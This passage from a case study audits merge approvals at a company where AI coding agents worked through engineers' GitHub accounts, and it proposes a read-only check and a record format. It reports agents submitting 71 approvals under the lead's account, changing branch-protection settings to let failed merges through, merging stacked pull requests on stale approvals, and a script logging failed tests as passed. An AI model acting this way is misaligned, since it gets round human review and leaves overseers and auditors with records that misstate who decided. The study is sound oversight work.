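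In the transition period, 18 merges failed. Agents had changed the protection settings to let most of these through, largely under a recorded emergency change. Fourteen received approval afterwards and four never did. An auditor would probably treat a late approval under an emergency procedure as less serious than no approval.

#### The 71 approvals that an agent submitted

All 263 merges into the main branch from 3 October passed, but 71 of them (27%) relied only on an approval that an agent had submitted through the lead's account. In 57 of those 71 cases, the change also showed signs of an agent's work, yet GitHub's record shows one colleague approving another's code.

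For some of the 71 changes, Manji had made the decision and an agent passed it on. For others, Manji left the decision to an agent with instructions to review critically. Nobody recorded which changes were which, so nobody can now find out.

The remaining 192 merges each had an approval from an engineer's account, but this doesn't prove that a person submitted every approval. One of the engineers used agents to prepare reviews, and the study had no logs from the engineers' machines.

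By the end of the study, 43 of the 71 changes had reached production, and Manji expects the auditor to sample from changes in production. Manji proposes telling the auditor about the agent-submitted approvals in the company's description of its system. This is right, because an auditor who found them independently might reasonably doubt the other approvals too.

#### Merges outside the protected branches

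All six failures in the enforced period happened on 14 October. Agents had split a redesign of the interface into a stack of eight pull requests. An engineer approved all eight within ten minutes and wrote a review of each. An agent then merged the upper seven, each into the branch below it, in 58 seconds.

Each merge changed the pull request beneath it, so six of the seven merged with an approval for an older version. The tests on the new versions all passed, but they started 8 to 11 minutes after the merges. The merges broke no company rule, because the rule covered only the main branch and production.

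The combined change had 1,325 changed lines in 56 files. When it reached the main branch, GitHub cancelled the old approval. The engineer then approved the new version, and the tests passed before the merge. The engineer gave that approval about 34 minutes after the agent finished combining the parts. At 200 lines an hour, reading the whole change would take more than six and a half hours. The engineer may have read some of it earlier, but the approvals and their timing can't show how much.

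#### Failed tests recorded as passed

On 1 October, a script merged four pull requests, and the company's log recorded their tests as passing. Three had failed the required check, and the check had not started on the fourth when it was merged. The script had read GitHub's combined status for the pull request instead of the result of the required check on the latest version. Branch protection would normally have blocked the merges, but it was off during the emergency work.

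The failures had a fairly harmless cause, a date-dependent test that was also failing on the main branch. But a script with the same fault could as easily merge a change that failed the payout tests and still log a pass. Manji found the error by checking the original test results, which is a good reason not to audit a merge script from its own log.

#### Approvals with conditions

On 16 October, one engineer approved two pull requests "with one precondition", that somebody first fix a figure that would otherwise pass as valid. GitHub has no conditional approval, so it recorded two ordinary approvals. Both changes merged through the lead's account without the fix. The engineer later opened a separate pull request to add the fix for one of them.

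A reviewer on a payments team might write "approved, once the bank's time limit for duplicate requests is confirmed" and assume somebody will check. An agent waiting for approval could merge the change immediately, before anyone does. Reviewers should put any condition in a request for changes, which can block the merge.

#### What the engineers read

Manji asked both engineers to rate, from one to five, how much they agreed that they had read and understood every changed line. One answered three and the other four. The engineer who answered three said, "I usually read a good part of the diff, but not every line." This engineer's review agents read the diff, ran the tests and drafted the review. The engineer then checked their findings and decided what to post.

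This is unsurprising given the volume of work. On days when an engineer approved anything, the median was 6.5 approvals. The pull request Manji gives as a typical example had 922 changed lines, which would take more than four and a half hours to read at 200 lines an hour.

Checking an agent's findings is less tiring than reading the whole diff, but it directs the engineer's attention to what the agent found. If the agent missed how the code rounds exact halves, an engineer working from its draft may not think to check it.

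Both engineers found review most useful when they tested a change against something outside the diff. They found little value in rereading a diff on its own or confirming what the tests already showed. In one case, a test passed in the automated run but failed in three of five runs on the engineer's machine. The engineers also weren't sure which pull requests an agent had prepared. When asked whether they knew, one answered two out of five and the other answered three.

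#### How far the results apply

The study covers one company, one repository and three people, and the enforced period lasted only two weeks. Manji directed the agents, had administrator rights, chose which incidents to describe and managed both engineers who answered the questions. Claude helped analyse the data and draft the paper. Outsiders can't check the underlying records because they are confidential, and no auditor had assessed them.

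These limits matter most for the percentages, since another company might have no agent-submitted approvals, or far more than 27%. They matter less for the study's main finding, because one case is enough to show that a perfect merge record can contain approvals that can't be shown to have come from a person.

### How to run the check

A company can run Manji's check on its own repository with read-only access to GitHub's data. The 786 pull requests took about a thousand requests, few enough to repeat every night. Someone other than the person who manages the agents should run it:

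1. Match every commit on the main branch to a merged pull request. A commit without one has bypassed the gate. Bashi AI had seven, all from its first two days.
2. For each pull request, note the author, the time of the merge and the head commit. Use the last commit in the pull request, because a squash merge creates a different one on the main branch.
3. Find the approvals that other accounts gave before the merge. Count only each reviewer's latest review, and ignore approvals that GitHub has dismissed. At least one must name the head commit.
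4. Find every run of the required check on the head commit that started before the merge. Ask GitHub for all attempts, since by default it returns only the latest.
5. Take the run that started last. It must have succeeded and finished before the merge.
6. Pass the pull request if it meets the conditions in steps 3 and 5. Otherwise, record the reason it failed.
7. Report the results separately for each destination branch, so that a good record on the main branch can't hide a poor one elsewhere.

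Suppose five changes to the payout code each merged at 11:00, and the head commit in each case was `b2`:

| Approval | Required check on `b2` | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ben, 10:40, on `b2` | Passed at 10:35 | Pass |
| Ben, 10:20, on the earlier commit `a1` | Passed at 10:35 | Fail: approval of an older version |
| Ben, 11:20, on `b2` | Passed at 10:35 | Fail: approved after the merge |
| Ben, 10:40, on `b2` | Failed at 10:50, passed at 11:10 | Fail: the pass came too late |
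| An agent using Ben's account, 10:40, on `b2` | Passed at 10:35 | Pass |

The last row shows the gap in Bashi AI's records. To close it, a payments team should change step 3 to count an approval only if it came from an account that no agent can use. None of Bashi AI's 263 merges would pass this stricter test, because agents worked through all three people's accounts. People may well have approved most of the merges, but the company couldn't prove it from GitHub's records.

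Like the merge gate itself, the check can't tell whether a reviewer understood the change.

### What to record

The most important thing to add is a record of who decided, made through a channel that agents can't use. Otherwise, an agent could write "Ben approved this" whether or not he did. If agents have their own accounts and can't use people's, Ben's approval on GitHub is good evidence that he made the decision.

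For the rounding fix, a complete record might look like this:

```
Change:             pull request 412, into main
Requested by:       Ana
Written by:         payments-agent account, session 7f3c
Decided by:         Ben, from his own account (no agent access)
Version approved:   b2
Version merged:     b2
Reviewer's checks:  full diff; $3.00 fee against the seller contract
Required check:     run 9051 on b2, passed 10:35
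Merged by:          Ben, 11:00
Exceptions:         none
Deployment:         build digest 4e81, approved by Carla
```

GitHub already stores much of this. Ben has to add the line about what the reviewer checked. That line is only his word, but it gives an auditor something specific to ask about. It also makes clear what the approval meant, which Bashi AI's records didn't.

If an agent merges a change, the record should identify the agent's session and the person whose instruction it followed. For a stack of changes, the company should record the branch each one was merged into and the approval of the final combined version.

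The company also needs a history of its merge rules, because GitHub's settings page shows only the current ones and an auditor may ask which applied on an earlier date. It should record who made each change to the protection settings, when and why. It should also record changes to the list of tests inside a required check, since a pass means little if nobody knows which tests ran. Bashi AI split its single test job into several during the study, but the check kept the same name.

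A company has to keep these records for as long as the audit requires. Claude Code deletes session logs after about 30 days, so Manji had none from before 14 September and couldn't trace who had submitted most of the earlier approvals. An audit can cover six months or a year, so if a company waits until the auditor asks for the evidence, it may already have been deleted.
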